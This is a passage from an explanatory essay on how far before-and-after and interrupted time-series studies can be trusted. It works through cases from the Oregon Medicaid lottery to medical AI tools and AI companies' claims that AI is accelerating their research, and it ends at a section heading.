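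Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015) extended the exercise to eight trials, including the Norwegian one, in *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*. The trials had randomised whole groups, such as clinics or hospitals, and provided nine comparisons. The intervals from the different analyses overlapped in eight of the nine.

Overlap in eight out of nine trials is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only four of the trials had at least six time points on each side of the start date, which Fretheim and colleagues regard as the minimum for a reliable result. The other series were so short or noisy that overlap means little, so the evidence comes mainly from the first four.

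The two methods agreed most clearly on an electronic alert that told doctors when a patient's record seemed to lack a diagnosis. Doctors with the alert immediately added many more diagnoses, and there was no similar rise among doctors without it. The effect then faded, probably because doctors had worked through a backlog of missing entries. The usual analysis of the trial, which averages over the whole period, would have missed this pattern. An AI tool that helps staff clear a backlog could produce the same pattern. The other case of agreement was the Norwegian prescribing programme, which included computerised decision support.

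The time series failed to match the randomised result in a trial of short educational messages on diabetes test reports. The share of patients with well-controlled blood sugar had been falling, and it stopped falling when the messages began, which made the messages look effective. But the decline stopped at the same time in practices that didn't receive them, and Fretheim and colleagues could not find out why. The series had 24 points before the messages and 35 after, so a longer record would not have prevented the mistake. Subtracting the control practices' figures at each date brought the time series into line with the trial.

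The fourth case, on specialist chest-pain units in British hospitals, counts as an agreement, but the two estimates are far apart. The trial analysis estimated that the units raised the share of chest-pain patients admitted to hospital by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.7 to a rise of 5.8). The time series estimated a fall of 5.2 points (1.3 to 9.0). The intervals overlap only between falls of 1.3 and 2.7 points. If the two estimates are treated as independent, which is only roughly right because both use the same hospitals' data, the 6.7-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors and would be statistically significant.

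It is unclear which of the two was wrong. Admissions had been rising slightly in the hospitals that got the units and falling slightly in the others, and the trial analysis did not allow for these trends. A time series that included the control hospitals gave a fall of 8.1 points. If the earlier trends would have continued, the time series was closer to the truth. If they were chance fluctuations, which are common when a trial randomises few hospitals, the time series created the effect by extending them.

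### The Oregon health insurance lottery

In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to allocate a limited number of Medicaid places to uninsured adults. About 90,000 people signed up and the state drew 30,000. Baicker and Svoronos used emergency department records for 24,646 people on the list who lived around Portland, of whom 9,626 had won.

People who lost the lottery averaged 1.02 emergency visits over the next 19 months, and winning raised this by 0.10 visits, or about 10%. Not every winner enrolled. For those who got Medicaid because they won, coverage raised visits by about 0.41. Baicker and Svoronos then left out the people who lost and analysed the winners' visits as an interrupted time series, with 31 two-week periods before the lottery and 41 after. They compared the result with the 0.10 rather than the 0.41, because the time series included every winner, enrolled or not.

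| Method | Estimated change in visits per winner | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | +0.101 | 0.029 |
| Plain before-and-after comparison | +0.037 | 0.012 |
| Time series | −0.280 | 0.087 |
| Time series, adjusted for flu | −0.291 | 0.104 |
| Time series, using each winner's own notification date | −0.228 | 0.056 |
| Time series, with the sign-up period modelled separately | −0.069 | 0.083 |

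In Oregon, the basic time series estimated that insurance cut emergency visits by more than a quarter of a visit per person, whereas the experiment found an increase. The difference was both statistically significant and large, so the two designs were discordant. The plain before-and-after comparison also found an increase, but only a little more than a third as large as the experiment's.

The most likely explanation is how people got onto the list. Sign-up opened in January 2008, two months before the first draw, and hospitals probably encouraged uninsured patients in their emergency departments to apply. People who happened to need emergency care that winter were therefore more likely to sign up, so emergency visits among people on the list rose sharply just before the lottery. This is the reverse of Ashenfelter's dip. The losers had joined the same list for the same reasons, so their visits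 also returned to normal and the experiment was unaffected.

The large false effect, an apparent fall of 0.28 visits per person, came mostly from extending a rising line for a year and a half. The line fitted to the period before the lottery rises from about 0.021 visits per person per fortnight to 0.028, and its projection reaches 0.038 by September 2009, but actual visits did not follow it. The model estimates an immediate drop of 0.0008 visits, which comes to 0.03 over 41 fortnights. It also estimates that the slope fell by 0.0003 visits per fortnight. The gap from the change in slope grows every fortnight and adds up to 0.0003 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 40) = 0.0003 × 820, or about 0.25, which is nearly nine-tenths of the apparent fall.

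The before-and-after comparison used the same inflated baseline but did not extend the rise into the future, so its error was much smaller.

An analyst with only the winners' records could have seen signs that the baseline was faulty. The sharpest break in the series came at the end of December 2007, just before sign-up opened, rather than in March 2008. Tests also found 11 significant breaks before the lottery, so the series had not followed a stable trend in that period. Trying several models was less useful, because all four versions of the time series showed a fall. An analyst might have found this agreement reassuring, but the models agreed because they shared the same faulty baseline.

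### Adding a comparison group

The failed time series on diabetes messages needed a comparison group to correct it, and there is good wider evidence for adding one. *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* combines 12 within-study comparisons of time series that had a comparison group. Ten used a randomised experiment as the benchmark, and two used a regression discontinuity study. The average bias was between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations, and all but one of the studies came within 0.10 of the benchmark. On the help desk, a bias of 0.10 standard deviations would be 2 minutes, or half of a 4-minute saving, but the average bias would be less than a minute.

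Those groups had long records and, presumably, some resemblance to the people who got the intervention. The economist Robert LaLonde (1986) showed how wrong estimates can be without these advantages, as Imbens and Xu (2024) recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. An American programme of the 1970s gave up to a year of work experience to people with very poor job prospects, and assigned places at random. By the experimental estimate, it raised men's earnings in 1978 by $886. LaLonde replaced the randomised control group with men from two national surveys and tried the methods that economists then used, including difference-in-differences. The estimates varied widely and were often large and negative.

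The groups differed too much for adjustments for age and schooling to make them comparable. In 1975 the men in the experiment earned about $3,000 on average, while those in the two surveys earned $14,000 and $19,000.

Dehejia and Wahba (1999) replied that the methods were at fault. They used propensity scores to keep only the survey members who resembled the participants, and came close to the experimental result. They included only men whose 1974 earnings were known, for whom the programme's effect was $1,794. Smith and Todd later found that this success depended heavily on which men and which characteristics the analysis included.

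Imbens and Xu reanalysed the same data with modern methods. With one of the surveys as the comparison group, every method gave a positive effect, and several came near $1,794. With the other, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. When they restricted that second comparison to similar men, the estimates were much closer together but negative, while the experiment gave $306 for the same group. Most of the modern estimates for LaLonde's original sample of men were also negative. Dehejia and Wahba's success seems to have depended on a fortunate combination of sample and survey.

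A placebo test would have cast doubt on these estimates even without an experiment. Imbens and Xu applied the same methods to earnings in 1975, before the training could have had any effect, and all of them estimated a large loss of earnings. That includes the methods that matched the experiment for 1978, so their accuracy was probably luck. An analyst who compares volunteers for an AI tool with a whole organisation's staff should likewise distrust a plausible result if the method fails a placebo test.

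### AI documentation tools

*Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 studies of AI tools that help clinicians write notes. It divided each study's effect by its standard deviation so that different measures could be combined. Seventeen of the studies measured time and had clinicians edit the AI's drafts. The average reduction in time was 0.72 standard deviations in the nine before-and-after studies (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.09) and the same in the eight studies with a comparison group over the same dates (0.29 to 1.15). The test for a difference between the designs gave a p-value of 0.98.

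This is very weak evidence that before-and-after studies of AI tools are unbiased. Given the two intervals, the difference between the designs has a margin of error of about ±0.56. A bias of 0.15, typical of what Thompson and colleagues found, would be far too small to detect, and so would one three times as large.

The studies also varied widely. Zhao and colleagues report that about 93% of the variation in results was beyond what chance would produce. Two groups of such different studies can have the same average for reasons unrelated to design. For instance, all seven studies that used invented or simulated patients had a comparison group, and they made up half of the studies with a comparison group in the analysis of time. They showed a somewhat larger average saving than studies in real clinics (0.86 against 0.69), though the difference was not significant. If simulation exaggerates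 the benefit, it could have hidden a similar exaggeration in the before-and-after studies.

The studies with a comparison group were also a weak benchmark. Zhao and colleagues class them all as non-randomised, although one randomly assigned each of 40 clinicians to start with either the AI tool or their usual method. Volunteers could therefore have biased both designs in the same direction, and agreement between the two would not reveal this. Small studies with disappointing effects on time also seem to be missing from the literature, which would inflate both averages.

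According to the review, 18 of the 23 studies appeared before 2025, so the estimated saving is out of date. The question about study design is less outdated, because the bias depends mainly on how clinics chose the users and the dates.

A within-study comparison on a single AI tool is much more informative than this kind of pooling. The UCLA scribe trial allows a small one, in which the before-and-after change among the Nabla doctors was more than 1.5 times the trial's estimate. In Baicker and Svoronos's terms, this comparison is underpowered, because the gap is large but the trial is too small to establish it firmly. Any organisation that randomises access to an AI tool and keeps its earlier logs can repeat the exercise with little extra work. It would then know how far to trust its before-and-after figures for the next tool, at least if it introduces that tool in a similar way.

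### What separates agreement from failure

Selection on a recent bad spell caused the most serious errors. It gave the estimate the wrong sign in Oregon, and it was part of the reason participants in LaLonde's data could not be matched with survey members. Baicker and Svoronos suggest avoiding a single time series for any programme that selects people by the outcome it is meant to change. For AI tools, that would rule out a single time series for staff who signed up because they were behind with their notes, or for the slowest fifth of a help desk.

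Outside shocks matter more when the effect is small. The diagnosis alert caused a jump larger than any ordinary monthly change, so the lack of a control group mattered little. In Oregon, emergency visits fluctuated by more than the 10% change that the lottery caused. Baicker and Svoronos show how unreliable this makes a trend, using yearly figures for the whole state and treating 2008 as the start date. With data up to 2010, the yearly trend in visits per 1,000 people appears to fall by 18 after 2008, but the change disappears when three more years of data are added. Despite such fluctuations, a before-and-after study can detect the effect of an AI tool that cuts a task from 30 minutes to 10, but probably not one that saves 5%.

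Whether whole sites or individuals received the intervention also seems to matter. If a hospital switches on a tool for everybody and counts every patient, nobody can select themselves into the "after" group. *Uncontrolled before-after studies* accepts this argument for changes to services, but warns that the mix of patients, referral patterns or staffing may still change at the same time. The time series for the diabetes messages was wrong even though the messages went to whole practices.

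We can't tell from these cases how much each factor contributes, because the factors tend to occur together. In Oregon, individuals signed up, many of them after a bad spell, and the outcome was noisy. In the trials that Fretheim and colleagues reanalysed, whole sites took part, with no obvious bad spell beforehand.

Those trials also make the time series look more reliable than it is likely to be in routine use. The clinics that got the intervention were chosen at random, so none received it because its own figures had just deteriorated. Discarding the control group afterwards tests whether outside events mislead the analyst, but it leaves out the bias that arises when managers choose the site and the date themselves. If a council buys an AI assistant for its most overloaded office after a bad winter, its time series is less likely to agree with an experiment than those in the nine comparisons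 were.

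## Reading published before-and-after studies of AI tools

Few published studies of AI tools can be checked against an experiment, so readers usually have to judge them from the paper alone. The four medical studies below each compare an organisation's figures before and after it introduced an AI tool. In each, the details that matter most for judging the result are in the methods and tables, not the abstract.

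### Stroke imaging in western Sweden

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can remove it with a catheter inserted at the groin, and the sooner they do so the better. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) followed 970 patients who had this procedure at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg between June 2021 and May 2024. Patients first scanned at one of the region's six smaller stroke centres travel to Sahlgrenska by ambulance.

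All the hospitals switched on Brainomix 360 Stroke on the same date in June 2022. The software marks bleeding and clots on brain scans, draws the blood-flow maps that radiologists used to make by hand, and puts the results in an app that the neurologist can open anywhere. The researchers compared the year before the switch with the first and second years after it.

The adjusted median time from first scan to groin puncture fell from 47 minutes to 36 and then 35. Most of the gain came from patients scanned at the smaller centres, whose median fell by 21 minutes, from 120 to 99. Among patients who went straight to Sahlgrenska, the change was not significant overall, although in working hours the median fell from 29 minutes to 23 and then 25. The overall fall of 11 or 12 minutes is therefore a poor guide to the change in either group.

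The study found no measurable improvement in patients' recovery. But Karlsson and colleagues calculate that it could have detected only a benefit much larger than a time saving of this size would produce, so the result is not evidence that faster treatment failed to help.

The study has no comparison group, so to rule out other explanations it relies mainly on a statement that the region made no other major changes to stroke care in those three years. The paper's tables give some reason for doubt. The share of patients under general anaesthesia rose from 66% to 75% and then 85%, and the number of patients treated rose from 294 in the software's first year to 378 in its second. The researchers adjusted for anaesthesia and for differences in the patients and hospitals, but not for whatever led Sahlgrenska to change its practice. Anaesthesia probably lengthens the preparation, so its increased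 use may have hidden some of the gain.

The baseline year is a bigger concern. It ran from June 2021 to May 2022 and included the pandemic's Omicron wave. If staff absences slowed transfers that winter, times would have recovered without any software. The region had also reorganised stroke care in the years before the study, for instance by having ambulance crews wait during the scan. Staff can take a long time to get used to new routines, so times may still have been improving because of the reorganisation, although Karlsson and colleagues count it as a strength because it leaves the software as the only new change. Quarterly medians for the baseline year, with about 75 patients each, would give some idea of whether times were already falling.

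The source of the timings also changed with the tool. Before June 2022 the researchers took scan times by hand from the hospitals' image archive, and afterwards from Brainomix's servers. They counted a blood-flow map as available when it reached the archive in the first period, but when it appeared in the app in the later ones. The new definition could easily account for the fall in the median wait for a map from 7 minutes to 6, but hardly for the 21-minute fall. If the new method had simply started timing later, the times for Sahlgrenska's own patients would have appeared to fall by the same amount, but they fell by a few minutes at most.

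It is less clear how the software could have saved 21 minutes. The maps arrived 3 minutes sooner at the smaller centres, which leaves 18 minutes to explain. Karlsson and colleagues suggest that doctors decided faster because they could see the scans themselves. Others have suggested that faster decisions let the first ambulance wait and take the patient onwards, but fewer ambulances did so in the second year, and times stayed short. The researchers think relief ambulances made up for this. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

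They also cite a randomised trial of a rival product, in which the time from scan to treatment fell by 10 minutes. That is similar to the Swedish figure, but the trial covered patients who arrived directly at a comprehensive stroke centre, the group in which the Swedish study found no significant change. The trial makes it more believable that such software saves time, but it does not confirm the saving for transferred patients.

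The Swedish data support the claim that patients from the smaller centres reached treatment about 20 minutes sooner after June 2022. The software plausibly contributed, but how much is unknown. Introducing the software at the seven hospitals a few months apart would have given a much better estimate of its effect.

### Three American lung nodule clinics

Radiologists often notice a small spot on the lung, called a nodule, on a scan done for another reason. Most nodules are harmless, but some are early cancers, and many patients never get the follow-up that guidelines recommend. Optellum, a British company, sells software that searches radiology reports for nodules, lists the patients for a clinic to review and scores their cancer risk from 1 to 10.

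*Real-world before-and-after evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis* (Lee, Borah and colleagues, 2026) compared three clinics after they adopted AI support with the same clinics in the same calendar months a year earlier. Each period totalled 12.5 months across the three clinics.

| Outcome | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients | 138 | 232 | 0.0002 |
| Patients who had a biopsy or surgery | 61 | 100 | 0.0085 |
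| Of these, patients whose nodule was benign | 15 | 35 | 0.22 (for the share) |
| Lung cancers | 37 | 48 | 0.32 |
| Early-stage lung cancers | 18 | 30 | 0.125 |
| Median days from scan to diagnosis | 58 | 57 | 0.26 |

Pairing each month with the same month a year earlier removes seasonal effects but not growth, and the clinics may have been growing anyway. The p-value of 0.0002 doesn't rule this out. The test gives that value whenever all 13 pairs of months (one of them a half-month) show a rise, since 2 ÷ 2¹³ is 0.00024, and a clinic that expanded steadily for other reasons would also have been busier in every month than a year before. Lee and colleagues list clinic capacity and the number of scans among the things that may have changed, but the clinics did not track either consistently. Repeating the comparison for the two years before the software arrived, as a placebo test, would have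 shown how fast each clinic was already growing.

The clinics also differed in how they found nodule patients before they adopted the tool. Site A had no system, and its new patients rose from 32 to 74. Site B relied on emails from the emergency department, and its new patients rose from 56 to 76 even though it lost an important source of cancer referrals. Site C, an academic centre with established referral routes, went from 50 to 82. At site A, much of the gain may have come from having any system at all. A clerk with a keyword search might have found many of the same patients, but the study has no data to test this.

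The count of new patients is unlikely to be a recording artefact, because these people attended a clinic. The benefit to them is less certain. Compared with the year before, 39 more patients had an invasive procedure, 20 more had a procedure for a nodule that turned out to be benign, and the clinics found 11 more cancers. At site B, cancer diagnoses fell from 19 to 17. Lee and colleagues emphasise that diagnosis times became more consistent, with the range for the middle half of patients narrowing from 125 days to 58. That analysis excluded diagnoses that took more than two years, and including them widens the later range to 84 days.

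Some of the authors work for Optellum, which helped design the study and write the paper, and ran the statistics. The clinics extracted and checked the data themselves, and the analysis script is public, so arithmetical errors and falsified counts are less of a worry. The vendor is more likely to have influenced the choice of analysis and the wording of the conclusions. Lee and colleagues describe their analysis strategy as prespecified, but they also write that they adopted paired months because their data, which covered more months, showed seasonal variation. A reader would want to see the result for all the months. They also rule out any inference about cause in the limitations section, yet conclude that the findings support the software's clinical utility.

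The study supports the narrower claim that the clinics saw about two-thirds more new patients after adopting the software. The software probably caused part of the rise, especially at site A. It is unclear whether it led to more cancers being caught early.

### A pathology laboratory in Antwerp

*Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* (Deman, Broeckx and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Belgian hospital group introduced an AI tool that highlights suspicious areas in prostate biopsies. The researchers compared 528 biopsies from 2023 with 526 from 2024 using a t-test, which assesses whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. They treated the first three months of 2024 as an adaptation period.

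| Outcome | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnaround in days, January–March | 1.65 | 1.94 | +0.29 |
| Turnaround in days, April–December | 2.09 | 1.71 | −0.38 |
| Extra stains per case, January–March | 2.98 | 2.26 | −0.72 |
| Extra stains per case, April–December | 2.89 | 2.13 | −0.76 |

Deman and colleagues report that turnaround fell by about 9 hours (0.38 days) once staff had adapted to the AI tool. But turnaround lengthened by more than that, 0.44 days, during the 2023 baseline year, when the tool was supposedly not in use. The researchers point this out and suggest, as a possible reason, that more prostate specialists were on site in early 2023.

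Deman and colleagues are candid in giving this explanation, but it weakens their main result. If staffing can change turnaround by 0.44 days, it could also have produced the 0.38-day change, and the paper gives no staffing figures for 2024. They attribute the tool's bad quarter to staffing and the learning curve, but credit the tool itself for its good months. Turnaround fell by about 0.17 days, or 4 hours, when each year is taken as a whole.

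The t-test treats every biopsy as independent evidence, but biopsies that wait for the same absent pathologist are all late together. The reported p-value of less than 0.001 therefore overstates the certainty, and even a correct p-value would not separate the effect of the tool from the effect of staffing.

The evidence on extra stains is much better. Pathologists order these when the first slide leaves them unsure. The number per case stayed nearly flat during 2023, even as staffing changed, then fell immediately in 2024 and stayed down. The drop also fits what the tool does, since a pathologist with a second opinion has less need of another test. The drop is about a quarter, though the paper reports it as a third. Deman and colleagues cite similar reductions in several other studies. One of these, a prospective trial, did not confirm the saving in pathologists' hands-on time reported by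 earlier work.

A new ordering policy could still have contributed, and there is no check on whether fewer stains led to more missed cancers. The laboratory tested the tool on 20 old cases before introducing it, and it matched the earlier diagnosis every time, but 20 out of 20 is compatible with an error rate as high as 14%. The paper's introduction also dates the tool's first use to 2023, which was meant to be the year without it. If some of the 2023 biopsies had AI support, the true effects are larger than the estimates.

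### Burnout before and after an AI scribe

*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* covers clinicians at six American health systems who answered a survey before they got a scribe called Abridge and again after 30 days with it. The share with burnout fell by 13.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 19.7), from 51.9% to 38.8%.

The abstract gives these percentages, but the discussion leads with "74% lower odds" of burnout, which sounds like a much larger improvement. The share of clinicians with burnout fell by about a quarter. The 74% comes from a model of how the odds change for an individual clinician, and does not mean that three-quarters of the burnt-out clinicians recovered.

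Of the 451 people who enrolled, 272 answered both surveys, and the burnout model includes only 186 of them, largely because one health system did not ask about burnout. Clinicians who disliked the scribe or were too exhausted to fill in another form may be over-represented among the 179 who dropped out. If the 13.1-point fall holds for all 272 who finished, and burnout did not change among the other 179, the fall across everyone who enrolled would be about 8 points. Burnout would have had to rise by about 20 points among those who left to cancel the improvement entirely. That seems unlikely within a month, so dropout could easily have exaggerated the effect but probably does not explain all of it.

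Even the clinicians who finished were volunteers whose answers were not anonymous, and some may have signed up during an unusually bad spell. For the secondary questions, the second survey added the words "With Abridge" to the statements used in the first, so clinicians were partly reviewing a product, not only describing their week. They reported spending 0.9 hours less a week on notes after clinic, or about 11 minutes a working day. The researchers compare this with earlier work on a different scribe, which found a fall of about 5 minutes a day after three months, and with a study of system logs, which found no significant reduction after six months.

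The two researchers who ran the statistics received no payment from Abridge, registered their plan and promised to publish a null result. But they registered it in December 2024, after the surveys had ended in October. They also used one-sided tests, which test only for improvement and halve the p-value. The improvement among obstetricians and gynaecologists has a p-value of 0.048, which would be about 0.096 in a two-sided test.

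The survey supports the claim that clinicians who volunteered and stayed felt less burnt out after a month. It is credible that the scribe caused some of this improvement, because the randomised trial in Wisconsin also found that a scribe reduced work exhaustion. The size of the change, 13 points, is much less certain, and a 30-day survey does not show how people will feel after a year.

### Progress at AI companies

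AI companies use their own tools for research, and many people want to know how much this speeds up the research. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both published figures on their progress that look like an interrupted time series. But neither series has a go-live date, because staff adopted AI tools gradually while the tools kept improving.

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, Google DeepMind concluded that its AI research had not significantly accelerated end to end, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, and DeepMind attributed the excess to more compute and organisational investment.

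AI tools may have contributed even if the trend line stays steady, because progress may get harder as models improve and would then have slowed without them. A single result above the line doesn't show that the tools helped. DeepMind knows how much extra compute it used, so its explanation deserves some weight, but outsiders can't check it without the figures. If Argon scored 10 points above trend, and earlier compute increases of the same size had added 6, then reorganisation, AI tools and luck would together account for the remaining 4. Even that split would be rough, because research agents use compute themselves and may help staff get more out of it.

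*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that a month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements differ in emphasis, but they may concern different months or measures. Neither includes an estimate of how much progress the lab would have made without the tools.

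OpenAI's series records pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026 to OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

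OpenAI tested every model on the same held-out sample of its own code, so the measure did not change partway through. But the steep line is based on only the few models since February, and a break in the series does not show what caused it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests an explanation that does not depend on AI tools. The commenter argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and had plenty of spare compute. The commenter does not insist that this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

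As a rough illustration of how much such a backlog could matter, suppose loss fell at 0.022 a year for two stalled years and then at 0.156 a year for six months. The total fall is 0.044 + 0.078 = 0.122 over two and a half years, or about 0.049 a year. That is a little over twice the earlier rate, whereas the rate in the last six months alone is about seven times the earlier rate. The baseline would have been unusually flat because results were delayed, which distorts the comparison much as a bad spell before go-live distorts an ordinary study.

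The choice of outcome also matters. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If AI tools had sped up only the later stage, the loss series would not have shown it. The loss series may also show a break that capability measures do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss.

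*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a formal Anthropic policy that sets two conditions for dramatic acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must be plausibly due to AI and not to compute or other inputs. A loss curve can help measure the speed of progress but is nearly useless for showing whether AI caused the increase.

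METR had much better evidence when it examined Anthropic from the inside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence METR had to redact had "multiple plausible interpretations". A company could learn more by giving a new internal model to half of its research teams a few weeks before the others, and comparing how much work of a fixed kind each half finishes.

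### Questions to ask, in order

A reader can sometimes stop after the earliest questions, because a change that comes from a new way of counting needs no further explanation. The answers to the later questions mostly narrow the claim.

1. **Did the measurement change along with the tool?** Look in the methods section for a new data source, a new definition or a reworded survey question.
2. **Who is in each period, and who is missing?** Compare the number of people who started with the number analysed, and check whether the mix of cases changed. If the tool affects who gets counted, as a tool that finds patients does, the paper should also report results for everyone who could have been counted.
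3. **How much did the outcome move before the tool arrived?** If it moved as much within the baseline as it did afterwards, the tool's effect is not distinguishable from ordinary variation. If the paper gives only one average for the whole baseline, ask the authors for monthly or quarterly figures.
4. **What else changed, and how do the authors know?** A dated list of changes, with staffing and workload figures, is worth far more than a sentence saying that there were none. It also helps to know why the organisation chose that start date.
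5. **Does the change fit the way the tool works?** It should appear in the step the tool affects, among the people who use it, and at about the right time. A large saving in a step the tool barely touches needs another explanation.
6. **Did anything that matters to patients or customers improve, and could the study have detected it?** A non-significant result from a small study is not evidence of no benefit.
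7. **Who chose the analysis, and had they already seen the data?** A vendor's involvement is a reason to look harder at exclusions, dates and outcomes, not a reason to throw the figures away.
8. **Is the conclusion still interesting if "after" replaces "because of"?** That is the claim an uncontrolled study has established. Anything more depends on the answers to the other questions.

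## When a before-and-after study is good enough

An organisation that has only an uncontrolled study still has to decide whether to renew a licence, extend the tool to other offices or switch it off. Medical researchers disagree about how much such a study can support.

### Two views of uncontrolled studies

Cochrane EPOC strongly discourages reviewers of health-service research from including uncontrolled before-and-after studies, because it is "difficult, if not impossible" to attribute causation from them. It advises reviewers to leave out even controlled before-and-after studies if either group has fewer than two sites. This rule would exclude the comparison between the council's call centre and its neighbour's.

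A reviewer who relaxed these rules could let the least reliable studies dominate. Suppose a small randomised experiment finds that AI help-desk assistants save 4 minutes a ticket, with a standard error of 2 minutes, and a large before-and-after study finds 6 minutes, with a standard error of 0.5. The usual method of combining results, which weights each study by its precision, would give the before-and-after study 16 times the weight of the experiment. The combined saving would be 5.9 minutes, almost the same as the before-and-after result, even though only the experiment is protected against drift.

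The Emergency Medicine Journal's editorial, *Uncontrolled before-after studies*, takes a milder position. The journal still publishes these studies, but expects to do so only in exceptional circumstances, such as a national policy change that would otherwise go unevaluated, or a pilot, run before a proper evaluation, that shows an important innovation can work. Authors have to justify the design and avoid unwarranted claims about cause. The editorial also questions the excuse that experiments are impractical, because a hospital can randomise periods of time to different ways of running a service. A council could likewise switch its assistant on in randomly chosen weeks, at least until staff come to depend on it.

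The main argument for accepting uncontrolled studies is that a service-wide change leaves little room for selection bias. According to the editorial, this argument holds only where patients, staff and researchers cannot opt in or out. Office staff can usually ignore an AI assistant, so the council would have to count every ticket, including those handled without it.

Supporters also point out that the alternative is often no evaluation. Some developers now refuse to work without AI, and a manager without a study will probably rely on anecdotes or the supplier's figures. *Much ado about something*, a reply to a similar defence of small trials during the Covid pandemic, disputes that any evidence is better than none. It argues that a study that is too weak can hide how uncertain people are and so discourage them from hedging. It concludes that the best option is sometimes to admit that there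 is no good evidence.

That objection is strong against a before-and-after study that reports a single figure, such as "the assistant saved 6 minutes", but weaker against one that also reports how much the outcome usually changes on its own. The two sides also need different things from a study. A Cochrane reviewer wants to know what an intervention does in general and can look for better studies, while a council deciding on next year's licence only needs to know whether the saving at its own help desk is worth the price.

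### Effects too large for bias to explain

Some effects are obvious without a controlled study. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) suggest recognising them by comparing the effect of a treatment (the signal) with what normally happens without it (the noise).

One of their examples is a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. In a technique called the mother's kiss, the mother blows into the child's mouth while the other nostril is blocked, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed in place for 720 periods of ten seconds. Glasziou and colleagues count the earlier removals as 0.5 instead of zero, to avoid dividing by zero, and get a rate ratio of:

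(1 ÷ 1) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440

If the bead was going to come out by itself at some point, the chance that it would do so in exactly that period is about 1 in 720.

| Treatment | Before | After | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's kiss | Bead stuck for two hours | Out within ten seconds | 1,440 |
| Laser for a port-wine stain, a kind of birthmark | Unchanged for ten years | Better within three months | 80 |
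| Surgery for acid reflux | 95% of patients had abnormal test results | 5% had them | 20 |

The ratio depends on how fast the change happens as well as how large it is. If the birthmark had taken two years to improve, its ratio would have been 10 instead of 80. The surgery example is closest to a study of an AI tool because it compares the same group's results before and after.

Glasziou and colleagues suggest trusting an effect without randomisation if the rate ratio is above 10 and the probability of seeing such a difference by chance is below 0.01. They chose 10 because simulations suggest that only implausibly strong confounding would produce ratios beyond 5 to 10, though they admit that any threshold is a matter of judgement. They contrast their examples with hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, for which non-randomised evidence was badly misleading but the relative risks were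 only about 2, or 0.5 if the comparison runs the other way.

A single case can meet one condition and fail the other. The birthmark stayed the same for 40 periods of three months and improved in the next, so the chance of a coincidence is about 1 in 41, or 0.02. One patient is not enough, but several would be. Glasziou and colleagues also warn that people tend to report successes, and they want carefully assembled series of cases. The only series they found for the mother's kiss reported success in 15 of 19 children.

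Peter McCulloch, an Oxford surgeon and co-author of the 2007 article, later tested whether dramatic effects hold up in further trials. His paper *The role of randomised trials in surgery* describes a search of the more than 80,000 trials in the Cochrane database for randomised trials in which a new treatment looked five times better than the alternative. In over a third of the cases with a suitable later trial, that trial found no significant benefit. The first result was fully reliable only at a ratio of 20, which four trials met. McCulloch attributes the failures to regression to the mean, because most dramatic results come from small trials and are partly due to luck.

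This is a warning about small numbers, not a direct test of the ratio of 10 that Glasziou and colleagues proposed for non-randomised evidence. It also does not show that 20 is safe, since four successes out of four are compatible with a failure rate of about half. But the warning applies to AI pilots. If a pilot reduces serious errors from 10 to 1 in the same number of cases, the ratio is 10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 78. The probability of so large a difference by chance is 0.012, so the result narrowly fails the test.

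Routine data usually include far more cases, which reduces the effect of chance but not of bias. A change in how an organisation counts can easily bias a before-and-after study by more than a factor of 10. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, used to group the security bugs its own staff found under a few entries in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. In Firefox 150, three entries covered 316 bugs. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each bug. Under that policy, the same 316 bugs would have produced more than 100 times as many entries, with no change in the software.

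### How close AI tools come

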